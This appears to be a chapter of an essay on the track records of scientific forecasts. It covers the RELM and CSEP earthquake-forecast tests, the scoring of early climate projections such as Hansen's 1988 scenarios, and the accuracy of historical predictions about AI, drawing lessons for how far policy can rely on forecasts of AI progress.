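A prediction, in the strict sense, specifies the place, size and short time window of one particular earthquake. A rate forecast gives the expected number of earthquakes of a given size in an area over some period. That number may be a small fraction of one. Seismologists have found no reliable way to predict individual earthquakes, but they can often forecast rates.

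The relative increase in earthquake risk and the absolute risk can call for different advice. During major aftershock sequences, short-term models have correctly raised the expected rate of earthquakes to 100 or even 1,000 times its long-run level, according to *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018). Suppose a swarm raises the daily chance of a destructive earthquake near a town a hundredfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Evacuating the town would almost certainly turn out to be a false alarm, but telling residents there is no danger would hide a large increase in risk. After the L'Aquila earthquake, an international commission advised Italy's government to give the public regularly updated probabilities.

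Rates are also easier to score, although a good score means little without a baseline for comparison. *Evaluating the RELM Test Results* (Sachs, Lee and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier forecast that marked "hot spots" in California. Sixteen of the 18 earthquakes of about magnitude 5 or more between 2000 and 2005 occurred in those hot spots. Critics asked whether a plain map of past small earthquakes would have done as well, and published comparisons reached opposite conclusions. Disputes like this one persuaded seismologists to hold a contest with rules everyone accepted beforehand.

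### The California experiment

In the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) experiment, competing teams had to submit their forecasts before 1 January 2006 and could not update them during the next five years. The organisers divided California and its surroundings into 7,682 cells about 10 km across, and split each cell into 41 magnitude ranges. A team covering the whole region had to state how many earthquakes it expected in each magnitude range of each cell, or 314,962 numbers in all. Everyone also agreed in advance which earthquake catalogue would supply the results.

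Only earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more counted. Sachs and colleagues explain that the organisers could expect at least 20 of these in five years, but only about two of magnitude 6 or more.

*Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I* (Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues, 2013) counts 17 forecasts in the experiment, while *First Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models Experiment* (Schorlemmer, Zechar and colleagues, 2010) counts 19. The larger figure includes corrected versions of two forecasts from a team that had found errors in its entries. The organisers accepted the corrections in November 2006 but scored them only on earthquakes after that date. Published accounts also differ on how many of the 17 original forecasts covered aftershocks as well as main earthquakes, because one team's forecast was misclassified.

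The tests asked four things about each forecast:

- **Number.** If a forecast expects 28.4 earthquakes and 30 occur, the standard formula for random counts (the Poisson distribution) gives a 66% chance of 30 or fewer. That is unremarkable. A forecast fails if the count falls in the most extreme 2.5% at either end.
- **Place.** This test sets the total aside and checks whether earthquakes fell where the forecast had put high rates.
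- **Size.** The mix of magnitudes should match the forecast mix.
- **Likelihood.** A computer uses the forecast to simulate thousands of possible earthquake catalogues. The forecast fails if it gives the real catalogue a lower probability than almost all the simulated ones.

The number test had a serious flaw. It assumed that earthquake counts follow a Poisson distribution, but earthquakes cluster, so the counts vary much more than that. Schorlemmer and colleagues divided the years from 1932 to 2004 into 2.5-year periods, which contained 15.45 qualifying earthquakes on average. The standard deviation was 10, compared with 3.9 for a Poisson distribution with the same mean. A forecast with exactly the right long-run rate could therefore easily fail. Halfway through the experiment, the test rejected five of the 12 original forecasts of main earthquakes because they forecast too many. When the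 count began about ten months later, it rejected only two of the same 12.

Seismologists added the separate tests of place and size after the experiment had started, and replaced the original method of comparing forecasts. The forecasts and the data were fixed in advance, but only part of the scoring was.

By the end of 2010, 31 qualifying earthquakes had occurred, in 22 of the cells. Eight were aftershocks of a magnitude 7.2 earthquake just south of the Mexican border, and another eight belonged to an earlier swarm near the same place, so the experiment produced far fewer than 31 independent results. The best forecast came from Agnès Helmstetter, Yan Kagan and David Jackson. They spread the location of each earthquake since 1981, down to magnitude 2, over the surrounding area, without using fault maps or measurements of plate motion. In the cells where earthquakes occurred, their forecast's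 average rate was about ten times that of a uniform forecast.

### Information gain

Of the five forecasts that Sachs and colleagues compared, a descendant of the hot-spot method gave the highest rate in eight of the 22 cells. The Helmstetter forecast did so in only four, yet it won overall. The usual measure for comparing two such forecasts is the information gain per earthquake, a relative of the logarithmic score:

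Information gain = (1/N) × Σ ln(new rate / baseline rate) + (baseline total − new total)/N

N is the number of earthquakes that occurred, and the sum covers the cells and magnitude ranges where they occurred. Each total is a forecast's expected number of earthquakes over the whole grid.

Suppose ten earthquakes occur and the two forecasts had the same expected total. For nine of the earthquakes, the new forecast gave twice the baseline's rate, which adds 9 × 0.693 = 6.24. For the tenth, it gave a thousandth of the baseline's rate, which subtracts 6.91. The average gain per earthquake is −0.67/10 = −0.07, so the new forecast scores worse than the baseline despite doing better on nine of the ten earthquakes. The hot-spot forecast had this kind of weakness, because three earthquakes in northern California struck where its forecast rate was close to zero.

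The second term prevents forecasters from improving their scores by raising every rate. If the baseline's total matches the number of earthquakes that occurred, a forecast that doubles every baseline rate gains 0.69 per earthquake from the first term but loses 1 from the second.

### Hindcast gains that disappeared

The losing forecasts used information that the winner did not, such as satellite measurements of ground deformation, so it was reasonable to expect a combination to do better. Rhoades, Gerstenberger and colleagues (2014), in *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models II*, built "hybrids" by multiplying the winner's rate in each cell by a factor based on a second forecast. They fitted the factors to the earthquakes of 2006–2010, adjusting three numbers for each two-forecast hybrid.

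Even after a statistical penalty for the adjustments, five of the 14 two-forecast hybrids were significantly better than the winner alone, whereas chance would have produced about one in 20. Rhoades and colleagues warned that such a penalty can never rule out overfitting, which means fitting a model to chance patterns in the data. They submitted 16 hybrids, including two that combined three forecasts, for a new prospective test.

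Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, scored them on the 40 qualifying earthquakes from 2011 to 2020. None was significantly more informative than the Helmstetter forecast, and three of the most promising did much worse:

| Forecast combined with the winner | Information gain, 2006–2010 (hindcast) | Information gain, 2011–2020 (prospective) |
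|---|---|---|
| Plate motion and fault data | about 0.25 | −0.42 |
| Hot spots | about 0.25 | −0.71 |
| Ground deformation, southern California | 0.57 | −0.68 |

A gain of 0.57 is equivalent to giving each earthquake 1.8 times the baseline's probability, and a gain of −0.68 to giving it about half. Across all of California, the only hybrids that did about as well as the baseline were the two that had scored significantly worse than it in the hindcast. Their rates differed very little from the baseline's, which limited how far their scores could fall below it.

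Bayona and colleagues think the main cause was that Rhoades's team had fitted the hybrids to too few earthquakes. For southern California there were at most 22, many from a single sequence. The hybrids forecast 44 for the following decade, but no more than 16 occurred. Some of the added forecasts also became less accurate. But this loss of accuracy cannot explain the failure of the ground-deformation hybrid, where overfitting is more likely, because the ground-deformation forecast itself did slightly better against the baseline in the second period than in the first.

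The prospective test has limits too. Seven of its 40 earthquakes struck within three days near Ridgecrest in July 2019, and no large earthquake ruptured one of the major known faults, where fault-based models should do best. The winning forecast was the best of those available, but its rates were still inaccurate, and it failed the tests of how many earthquakes would occur over the decade and where.

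Hindcast gains sometimes hold up in later tests. Another hybrid, a worldwide model called GEAR1, combines data on past earthquakes and ground deformation. Its designers fitted it to 1,085 earthquakes of about magnitude 6 or more, and it then beat both of its components on 651 later ones. Gains from fits to only 20 or 30 earthquakes had not lasted. Models of AI progress often rest on a few dozen measurements, and the leading AI systems resemble one another more than distant earthquakes do, so a good fit to past data is weak evidence that such a model will forecast well.

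### Testing centres around the world

The California experiment grew into the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, or CSEP, which began in 2007. By 2018 its testing centres in California, New Zealand, Japan and Europe were together evaluating more than 400 models and versions of models. Italy's experiment started on 1 August 2009, less than four months after the L'Aquila earthquake, with 18 five- and ten-year forecasts (Zechar, Marzocchi and Wiemer, 2010, *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts*).

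The centres' rules remove most of the choices a forecaster could make after seeing the results. All teams forecast the same region, period and range of magnitudes, and an independent agency supplies the earthquake data. A team that changes its model has to enter it as a new one, with a new starting date. The centres also keep the data and code behind each result so anyone can repeat the calculation.

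For daily forecasts, teams hand over their code and the centre runs it. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes how the California centre installed each program and ran it every day without its authors' involvement, using only data on earthquakes that had already happened.

These precautions also rule out a common compromise, in which researchers build a model on data up to some past date and test it on the years after. Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer (2017), in *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California*, do not consider this test rigorous, because hindsight can still shape the model, as in any hindcast.

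### What official forecasts can do now

Agencies in Italy, New Zealand and the United States now publish short-term earthquake forecasts. Most of their models are based on how earthquakes trigger other earthquakes. The expected number of aftershocks jumps after an earthquake, then falls quickly at first and more slowly later. Officials can use such forecasts to decide, for example, when rescuers may enter damaged buildings.

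The largest test of these models so far came out in August 2026. Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*, examined 51,625 next-day forecasts from 27 models, made between 2007 and 2018, when 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more occurred. They concentrated on 21 of the models. For about two-thirds of these, the locations of the earthquakes were statistically consistent with the forecasts.

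How well the forecasts did on the number of earthquakes depended heavily on the test. Only two of the 21 forecasts passed the old Poisson test, but 20 passed one that allows for clustering. The second test is fairer, though its wider margins also make it easier to pass. The totals are more informative. One model used for aftershocks forecast 254 earthquakes over about eight years, and 246 occurred, but only nine of the 21 forecasts came within 20% of the actual number.

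On the first day of each of four major earthquake sequences, every model forecast too few earthquakes. Over the next two weeks, more than 80% of the models produced forecasts consistent with the daily counts in three of the sequences. After the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of 2010, the forecasts stayed too low for two more days. Officials can therefore defer to the better models about aftershocks, but these models give little warning of the earthquake that starts a sequence.

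Governments defer more to long-term forecasts. Schorlemmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that hazard estimates from UCERF2, an official forecast for California, set the state's building codes and insurance rates. Strader and colleagues found UCERF2 consistent with the earthquakes of both 2006–2010 and 2011–2015. However, the simpler Helmstetter forecast did better in the second period, the only one that tested UCERF2 prospectively. This result is a good reason to use small earthquakes in official models, but not to discard UCERF2, because most earthquakes in the test were too small to matter much for building codes.

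Hazard maps also estimate how strongly the ground will shake. In a pilot test, recent US maps agreed with measured shaking in the central and eastern states. In California they matched the strongest jolts but overestimated the slower shaking that affects taller buildings. Such tests work only for whole regions, since a single site rarely shakes hard enough to provide a useful result.

### When the large events are rare

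Nobody can check the most important official forecasts in this way. UCERF2 gave a 67% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the Los Angeles area within 30 years, and its successor gave 60%. Each forecast will eventually have only one result for that area, which is not enough to show which figure was better. *Exceedance Probabilities for Large Earthquakes From DIY Local Earthquake Ensemble Nowcasting* (2026) presents a new method and describes the similarity between its results and these official figures as a useful benchmark. But agreement with forecasts that nobody has been able to score does not show that the method is accurate, particularly when they all draw on the same past earthquakes.

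Seismologists can still estimate how often large earthquakes occur, because earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each additional unit of magnitude. If California has 20 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in five years, it should have about two of magnitude 6 or more and 0.2 of magnitude 7 or more. At that rate, it would take 500 years to record 20 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more in California. The whole world has that many in less than two years, so a global test is much quicker, but its results apply to California only if faults elsewhere behave enough like those in California.

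A forecast of earthquake rates is enough for a building code, because engineers need to know roughly how strong the shaking may be during a building's life, not when it will happen. A code that is somewhat too strict wastes money but doesn't force residents to leave the city. The same forecast would not justify an evacuation, because timing matters most there. A government can therefore defer strongly to a forecast of rates and still be right to ignore every prediction of a particular earthquake.

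People who forecast AI disasters have neither of these substitutes for a long record. No one has established how much rarer AI incidents become with each tenfold increase in harm, and Kapoor and Narayanan's continuity hypothesis, that small incidents will come before large ones, does not give a rate. Forecasters also cannot collect independent results from many countries, because much of the world uses AI systems from the same few companies. Like seismologists, they could still choose protections that do not depend on knowing when a disaster will happen, and register forecasts of smaller, more frequent events before the results are known.

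## Climate projection: policy use before verification

Climate scientists have only one planet and must wait decades to test a projection of its warming, whereas earthquake forecasters can collect results from small earthquakes while they wait for a large one. Governments nevertheless signed a climate treaty in 1992, when most projections were still too recent to score. Researchers later found that the projections of global temperature were mostly right. No other field offers a better precedent for relying on forecasts that have no track record, so it matters what evidence governments had at the time.

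### From the Charney report to the climate treaty

In 1979 the White House science office asked the US National Academy of Sciences how certain anyone could be about the warming effect of carbon dioxide. Nine scientists met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, under Jule Charney, who had helped make the first computer weather forecasts on ENIAC. They considered what would happen if carbon dioxide rose on a known schedule, and did not try to predict how much fuel people would burn. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979) estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm Earth's surface by about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way.

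The Charney panel based its estimate of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide on five model results, only one of which had been published. Syukuro Manabe's group in Princeton had produced three, between 2°C and 3°C, and James Hansen's group at NASA had produced two, 3.5°C and 3.9°C. The panel thought that Manabe's models underestimated some effects and Hansen's overestimated them, so it took 2°C as a lower bound and 3.5°C, from the more realistic of Hansen's two models, as an upper one. It then allowed another 0.5°C for error at the bottom and 1°C at the top, which gave a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C. The panel called its bounds "at best informed guesses". Carbon dioxide is still only about 50% above its pre-industrial level, so nobody has yet been able to check the estimate directly.

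The report also gave a physical reason for the warning in its foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." Oceans absorb heat slowly and could delay the warming by decades, so by the time anyone noticed it, much more might already be unavoidable.

Eleven years later, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its first assessment. Its *Policymakers Summary* predicted warming of about 0.3°C per decade if governments did little to limit emissions, with a range of 0.2°C to 0.5°C, and about 1°C in total by 2025. It said that natural variability could explain most of the warming so far, and that unequivocal detection of the human effect was unlikely for at least another decade.

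Governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change on 9 May 1992. Article 3 states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. But the convention set no binding limits on any country's emissions. Governments agreed the first such limits only in 1997, at Kyoto.

Policy came to defer more to climate projections in 2009, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health. Most federal climate rules came to depend on that finding. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2025), in *How the DOE and EPA used and misused my research*, quotes the agency's later statement that its temperature projections had come mainly from the IPCC's 2007 report. By 2009, researchers had compared a few well-known projections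 with the actual warming, but nobody had reviewed the whole record.

### What governments had instead of a record

The IPCC told policymakers in 1990 that climate predictions, unlike weather forecasts, could not be checked the next day. It offered other reasons for confidence in them, the best of which was the physics behind the predictions.

Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation that would otherwise escape to space. Charney's panel estimated the effect of doubling it at about 4 watts per square metre and trusted that figure to within 25%, because researchers had tested the underlying methods against laboratory measurements and satellite data. Earth sends about 240 watts per square metre back to space, as much as a body at 255 kelvin emits. This radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature, so one degree of warming releases another 4 × 240/255 = 3.8 watts per square metre.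 By this rough estimate, the planet has to warm by about 1°C to shed the extra 4 watts.

The other 2°C of the panel's estimate came from feedbacks, which scientists understood less well. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and a warmer planet has less snow and ice to reflect sunlight. Clouds could add to the warming or reduce it. In 1990 the IPCC still thought uncertainty about clouds alone could change the warming by a factor of two. Scientists had therefore established the direction of change and its rough size, but not whether to expect 1.5°C or 4.5°C. The panel looked for any overlooked effect that could make the warming negligible and found none, though it conceded it could never be sure.

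Agreement between models was a second reason for confidence. The Princeton and NASA groups had built their models independently, with different treatments of clouds, snow and geography, and much simpler models gave similar results. This is better evidence than five runs of one model would be. But agreement can't expose a mistake that all the models share, and neither group's model included heat transport by ocean currents.

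Modellers could also try to reproduce past climates. By 1990 their models captured the main rain belts, the contrast between summer and winter, and important features of the last ice age, but made large errors over areas less than about 2,000 km across. Models that joined a full ocean to the atmosphere drifted away from the real climate unless their developers adjusted the exchange of heat between the two. Such hindcasts help find faults, but if a model needs correcting towards today's climate, its match with that climate is little evidence of its skill.

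Several hundred scientists from 25 countries prepared and reviewed the IPCC's *Climate change* (1990) under a formal procedure. The report's summary separated what its authors were certain of, what they calculated with confidence, what they predicted from models and what they judged. They reported, for example, that most models gave close to 4°C of warming for doubled carbon dioxide, but they chose 2.5°C as their best estimate because the warming so far suggested a lower figure. An official could see that this estimate was partly a judgment, which is hard to see from a probability alone. But the procedure could not correct an error that all the scientists shared.

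### Verified, or adequate for a purpose

Philosophers and historians of science disagreed about what this evidence could establish. Naomi Oreskes and two co-authors argued in *Science* in 1994 that nobody can verify a numerical model of the Earth, because verifying a model means showing that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system such as a mathematical proof. A model of the climate or of groundwater depends on inputs that nobody knows completely, so it may match the observations because two errors cancel, and a different model may match them just as well. Oreskes and her co-authors accepted that successful tests give a model some support, but worried that officials would take "verified" as a guarantee.

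In work published from 2009 onwards, the philosopher Wendy Parker argued that evidence can support the claim that a climate model is adequate for a particular purpose, such as projecting the change in global temperature over fifty years to within half a degree. The same model may be useless for projecting rainfall in one valley. Trying to confirm the model as a whole makes little sense, because every climate model is false in some respects, as its developers know.

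Parker's question is more useful to an official, who has to decide what to use a model for and doesn't need it to be true. It also fits how modellers now assess their own work. RealClimate (2025), a site run by climate scientists, argues that people should judge the usefulness of models by variable and by generation, and finds the latest models clearly better for Arctic sea ice than those of about 2004. But Parker's approach does not remove the difficulty Oreskes raised. Someone who calls a model adequate for 2070 because of its results up to 2020 still has to argue that those results did not come from cancelling errors.

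### Seventeen old projections

By 2020 enough time had passed to test early climate projections properly. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) searched for every early paper that projected both future temperature and the carbon dioxide driving it, and added the projections from IPCC reports. This gave them 18 projections. Their main results cover the 17 published from 1970 to 2001 and leave out one from 2007, because ten years of warming were too few to judge it.

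"Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections" first compared each projected rate of warming with the observed rate, from the year of publication to 2017 or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. It counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% range for the difference between the two rates included zero.

The second comparison allowed for wrong assumptions about emissions. A forcing is a change in the planet's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre, such as the 4 watts from doubled carbon dioxide. Hausfather and colleagues divided each projection's warming by its assumed increase in forcing, did the same with the observed figures, and scaled both to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

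Implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

A model with good physics should get this ratio right even if its authors expected far too much coal.

| Comparison | Consistent | Too much warming | Too little warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Warming per unit of forcing | 14 | 2 | 1 |

Five projections failed the first test but passed the second, which adjusted for forcing. One, J. Murray Mitchell's from 1970, did the reverse. It had matched the actual warming almost perfectly, but only because it combined too strong a response with too small an increase in forcing, so the adjustment rightly counted against it. Oreskes and her co-authors had warned about this kind of accidental match.

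Hausfather and colleagues also calculated skill against a baseline of no change in temperature. The average score was 0.69 both before and after the adjustment. Scores rose for eight projections, fell for eight and stayed the same for one, so the adjustment did not consistently favour the models. Because nobody knows the actual forcings exactly, it also widened the margin of error for 13 of the 17 projections, which made it easier for them to count as "consistent". But skill scores also rose for all five projections that moved from fail to pass, so wider margins do not fully explain the change.

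"No change" is an easy baseline to beat for a projection from the 1990s, when the planet was visibly warming. It was a plausible forecast in 1970, when people thought the world had been cooling for decades, and extrapolating that trend would have been even less accurate. The early projections therefore deserve more credit than later ones with similar scores.

The 17 projections are also far from independent. Five came from Hansen's papers, and all 17 were tested against the same few decades of warming. If a natural cycle had happened to warm the Earth after 1970, nearly all of them would have looked accurate.

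### Adjusting Hansen's 1988 projection

The projections in Hansen's second paper became the most famous of these because he presented them to the US Senate in the hot summer of 1988. Of the paper's three scenarios, A assumed fast growth in emissions, C assumed drastic cuts, and B fell between them. Hansen considered B perhaps the most plausible.

Up to 2017, Scenario B projected 54% more warming than occurred. But it also assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and more of the industrial gases that damage the ozone layer. Dividing one by the other gives the error in warming per unit of forcing:

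1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21

The model therefore responded about 21% too strongly, which is within the margin of error. Wrong assumptions about gases account for roughly 60% of the original forecast error, and the rest may well come from a fault in the model. It warmed by 4.2°C for doubled carbon dioxide, while Charney's panel had thought 3°C most likely.

| Scenario | Assumed growth in forcing | Skill before adjustment | Skill after adjustment |
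|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% faster than actual | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | 27% faster than actual | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C | Almost none after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

All three scenarios came from one model, so a perfect adjustment would give them the same score. The adjustment fails for Scenario C because the oceans respond slowly. If forcing stops growing, the planet keeps warming for decades in response to the forcing already there, and dividing that warming by a small increase in forcing makes the model look much too sensitive. Gavin Schmidt, one of Hausfather's co-authors, acknowledges this failure in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019).

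The size of Hansen's error also depends on the period compared. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, starts in 1984 and includes the recent very warm years. It reports observed warming of 0.23°C per decade, compared with projections of 0.35°C, 0.29°C and 0.15°C for Scenarios A, B and C. Scenario B's warming rate was therefore about 26% too high before any adjustment.

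Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and frequent critic of climate modellers, objected in a comment below Schmidt's article. He agreed that nobody should blame Hansen for failing to predict energy use or policy. But Hansen had offered several scenarios to cover that uncertainty, and in Pielke's view the actual temperatures had fallen outside their range. The observed trend lies between Scenarios B and C, so this is true only if one discards C as unrealistic, as Pielke did. His complaint that defenders had called several conflicting IPCC projections correct was stronger, because a test with wide enough margins can pass forecasts that cannot all be right.

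### When an adjustment is fair

Adjusting Hansen's projection is a fair test of its physics because he had published his assumptions as numbers, so anyone could replace them without asking him what he had meant. Other scientists measured the actual greenhouse gas levels, and Hausfather and colleagues applied one formula to every projection, including those it made look less accurate. An adjustment only excuses the error if the forecaster names the faulty assumption after a miss, or adjusts only the misses.

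The adjustment can still excuse too much error, because assumptions about forcing depend on scientists' calculations of how much emitted carbon dioxide will stay in the air, as well as on human choices. In 1990 the IPCC's models differed by almost a factor of two on this for the same emissions. Replacing projected concentrations with real ones hides errors in that calculation as well as in the guesses about coal and methane.

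In 1990 the IPCC predicted that the world would warm by about 1°C in the 35 years to 2025. At the observed rate of 0.23°C per decade, it warmed by about 0.8°C. The IPCC's main scenario had assumed that forcing would grow 55% faster than it did, and the record should include scores both with and without an adjustment for that error. The unadjusted score is the right one for someone who designed a sea wall in 1990, because they needed to know how warm the world would be, whatever the cause of any error. The prediction did fairly well on that score. The adjusted score is more useful to a government choosing between emissions policies, because it has to know how much difference a given cut would make.

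A detailed record can also be quoted selectively. In 2025 the US Department of Energy issued a report critical of mainstream climate science. Hausfather complains that it used one chart from the 2020 study's supplement, showing that many early models overestimated future carbon dioxide, but omitted the finding that most had projected the warming well. Many of those models had left out other greenhouse gases, so their total forcing was often too low. The good track record did little to protect the policy built on it. That summer the EPA proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding, though Chemnick (2025), in *DOE climate report could create problems for EPA*, reports that the proposal relied mostly on a new reading of the law.

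### Regions, overly warm models and record heat

Hausfather and colleagues evaluated only projections of global average temperature. Charney's panel did not consider the models of 1979 at all reliable for regional change. In 1990 the IPCC had low confidence in its regional estimates, which included a 15–20% fall in summer soil moisture in central North America by 2030. It could not say whether tropical storms would become more or less frequent or intense. Farmers and flood engineers need such details far more than a global average, so the models' good record is for the part of the forecast that was easiest to get right and least useful to them.

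Newer climate models have not always been more accurate, even for global average temperature. *Comparing climate models with observations* (Hausfather, Skeptical Science, December 2025) reports that the generation of models run around 2020 simulated warming about 25% faster than observed since 1970. Models from about 2004 and 2011 had done better. The difference came from a group of "hot" models, some of which simulated more than 5°C of warming for doubled carbon dioxide. For its 2021 report, the IPCC stopped relying on a simple average of the models and produced its own assessed range. Hausfather and others later proposed screening out models that responded too strongly or too weakly.

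Record heat followed in 2023 and 2024. Over the past 15 years the world has warmed at about 0.4°C per decade, which is faster than nearly all the models from 2004 and 2011 projected for recent years and close to the average of the 2020 generation. Hausfather thinks natural swings probably explain part of this fast warming, because the period began with a cool La Niña and ended soon after a warm El Niño. He estimates the human contribution at about 0.27°C per decade and considers it too early to say whether the hot models were right.

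There is evidence that scientists too quickly dismissed the models that project the most warming. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, used a statistical method to remove natural variability from the temperature record, and found that this variability had made earlier estimates of future warming too low. They also compared models with satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the atmosphere. They estimate that if carbon dioxide grows by 1% a year, warming will be 1.9–2.6°C when it doubles, compared with the IPCC's range of 1.2–2.4°C. A model that gives 2.4°C would fail Hausfather's screen, which has an upper limit of 2.2°C, but fall well within the new range.

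Other satellite results support this. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reports that the planet's energy imbalance, the amount by which incoming energy exceeds outgoing energy, is now almost double what models predicted. But Gyuleva and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead if all the models share the same error in the pattern of ocean warming. *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) quotes an outside climate scientist, Drew Shindell, who welcomes the correction for natural variability but is not yet convinced that the energy measurements are a good way to rank models.

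The main finding about the old projections still holds after the record heat, but the heat shows how easily 15 years of data can mislead. From 1998 to 2012, warming seemed to slow and the models looked too hot. Observed temperatures are now further above the projections of the 2011 models than they were below them then. A government that had revised its policy after either period would have been reacting partly to chance.

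### Whether AI forecasters have a substitute

Narayanan and Kapoor accept a sound theory in place of a track record, and climate projection supports their view. But the theory had to meet a high standard. Physicists had tested its central calculation in laboratories for reasons unrelated to forecasting, and it gave the direction and rough size of the warming before anyone ran a large climate model.

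AI forecasting has no comparable basis in tested physics. Its "scaling laws", which relate the computing power used in training to a model's error in predicting text, are curves fitted to results. They do not show how much useful ability, let alone harm, follows from a given fall in error. In climate terms, they are closer to an estimate of forcing than to an estimate of how much the planet will warm. Forecasters could still state their assumptions about computing power in advance, so that others could later adjust for them as Hausfather and colleagues did.

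Agreement among AI forecasts is also weaker evidence than agreement between the Princeton and NASA climate models, because many AI forecasters extrapolate from the same few benchmark results and read one another's work. They could more easily copy the IPCC's practice of labelling each claim as a calculation or a judgment, which would help officials even if most claims turned out to be judgments.

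The 1992 climate treaty is only a modest precedent for acting on forecasts before they are verified. Governments had tested physics and a broad scientific assessment, yet they began with general commitments and no binding limits. Advocates of faster action on AI can respond by citing the Charney report's warning that climate damage may be unavoidable by the time it is visible. That warning was based on how much heat the oceans can absorb, which scientists could estimate from measurements. No such measurement supports the equivalent claim that dangerous AI systems will arrive before any clear sign of danger.

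## Predictions about AI from the 1950s to the 2022 tournament

AI forecasters have no tested physics to rely on, so their track record matters more. That record goes back to the first computers. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that within about fifty years a computer would fool the average questioner 30% of the time in a five-minute typed conversation. No program had done so by 2000. His prediction came true about 25 years late, when people in a 2025 experiment at the University of California San Diego mistook OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

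In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's first deadline. The second deadline passed in 1985, and machines still can't do every human job.

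*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) covers five well-known cases. One is the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers thought ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer. Such cases help explain why a prediction failed. But people remember predictions because they were bold, so the famous ones are weak evidence of how accurate predictions usually are.

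### A database of dated predictions

For *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), researchers at the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range and the median answer if it was a survey.

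Predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, and even experts often disagreed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that it was 16 to 25 years away. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 34% fell in that range, as did 39% of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. They concluded that experts did no better than non-experts.

That conclusion rests on a spreadsheet error, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The database had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person had arrived at the date, in which one of the possible entries was "expert authority". At least five people, including Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, therefore counted as experts for some of their predictions and as non-experts for others. Armstrong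 and Sotala agree that this was a mistake. Armstrong then regrouped the data by profession:

| Group | Human-level AI 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they seem to have expected different things. That doesn't show which group was more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion about who chooses to work on AI applies here too.

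Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions had already failed and that these looked much like the rest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because human-level AI did not exist in 2012. No prediction could have come true by then, so the failed predictions, which had named too early a date, could only be compared with ones that were still open.

People who gave the popular answer in 2012, that human-level AI was about twenty years away, were predicting it for 2028–2037, and Daniel Kokotajlo's median of 2030 falls within that period. If human-level AI arrives then, they will have been right, unlike the people who said "about twenty years" in 1970, even if neither group had better reasons.

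Published predictions also overrepresent people who enjoy making them. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the 1970s apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014, but a whole survey counts as one prediction under Armstrong's rules.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reduce this problem because the organisers choose whom to ask. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 answered. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to winning the World Series of Poker.

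Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities graded the answers in February 2023, in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*. He judged that AI had publicly met 10 of the 32 milestones, while the researchers' answers implied it would meet about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who says 50% every time.

But a constant forecast of 31%, the share of milestones that AI actually met, would have scored 0.215. This is a demanding baseline, because nobody knew that share in 2016. Levermore rounded the researchers' answers down to a 10%, 50% or 90% chance for each milestone. AI met six of the 24 milestones in the 10% group, three of the seven in the 50% group and the only one in the 90% group. The researchers had a good idea of how many milestones AI would meet, but only a weak idea of which ones. Rounding does not explain this, because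 estimating the probabilities between their answers gives a score of about 0.22.

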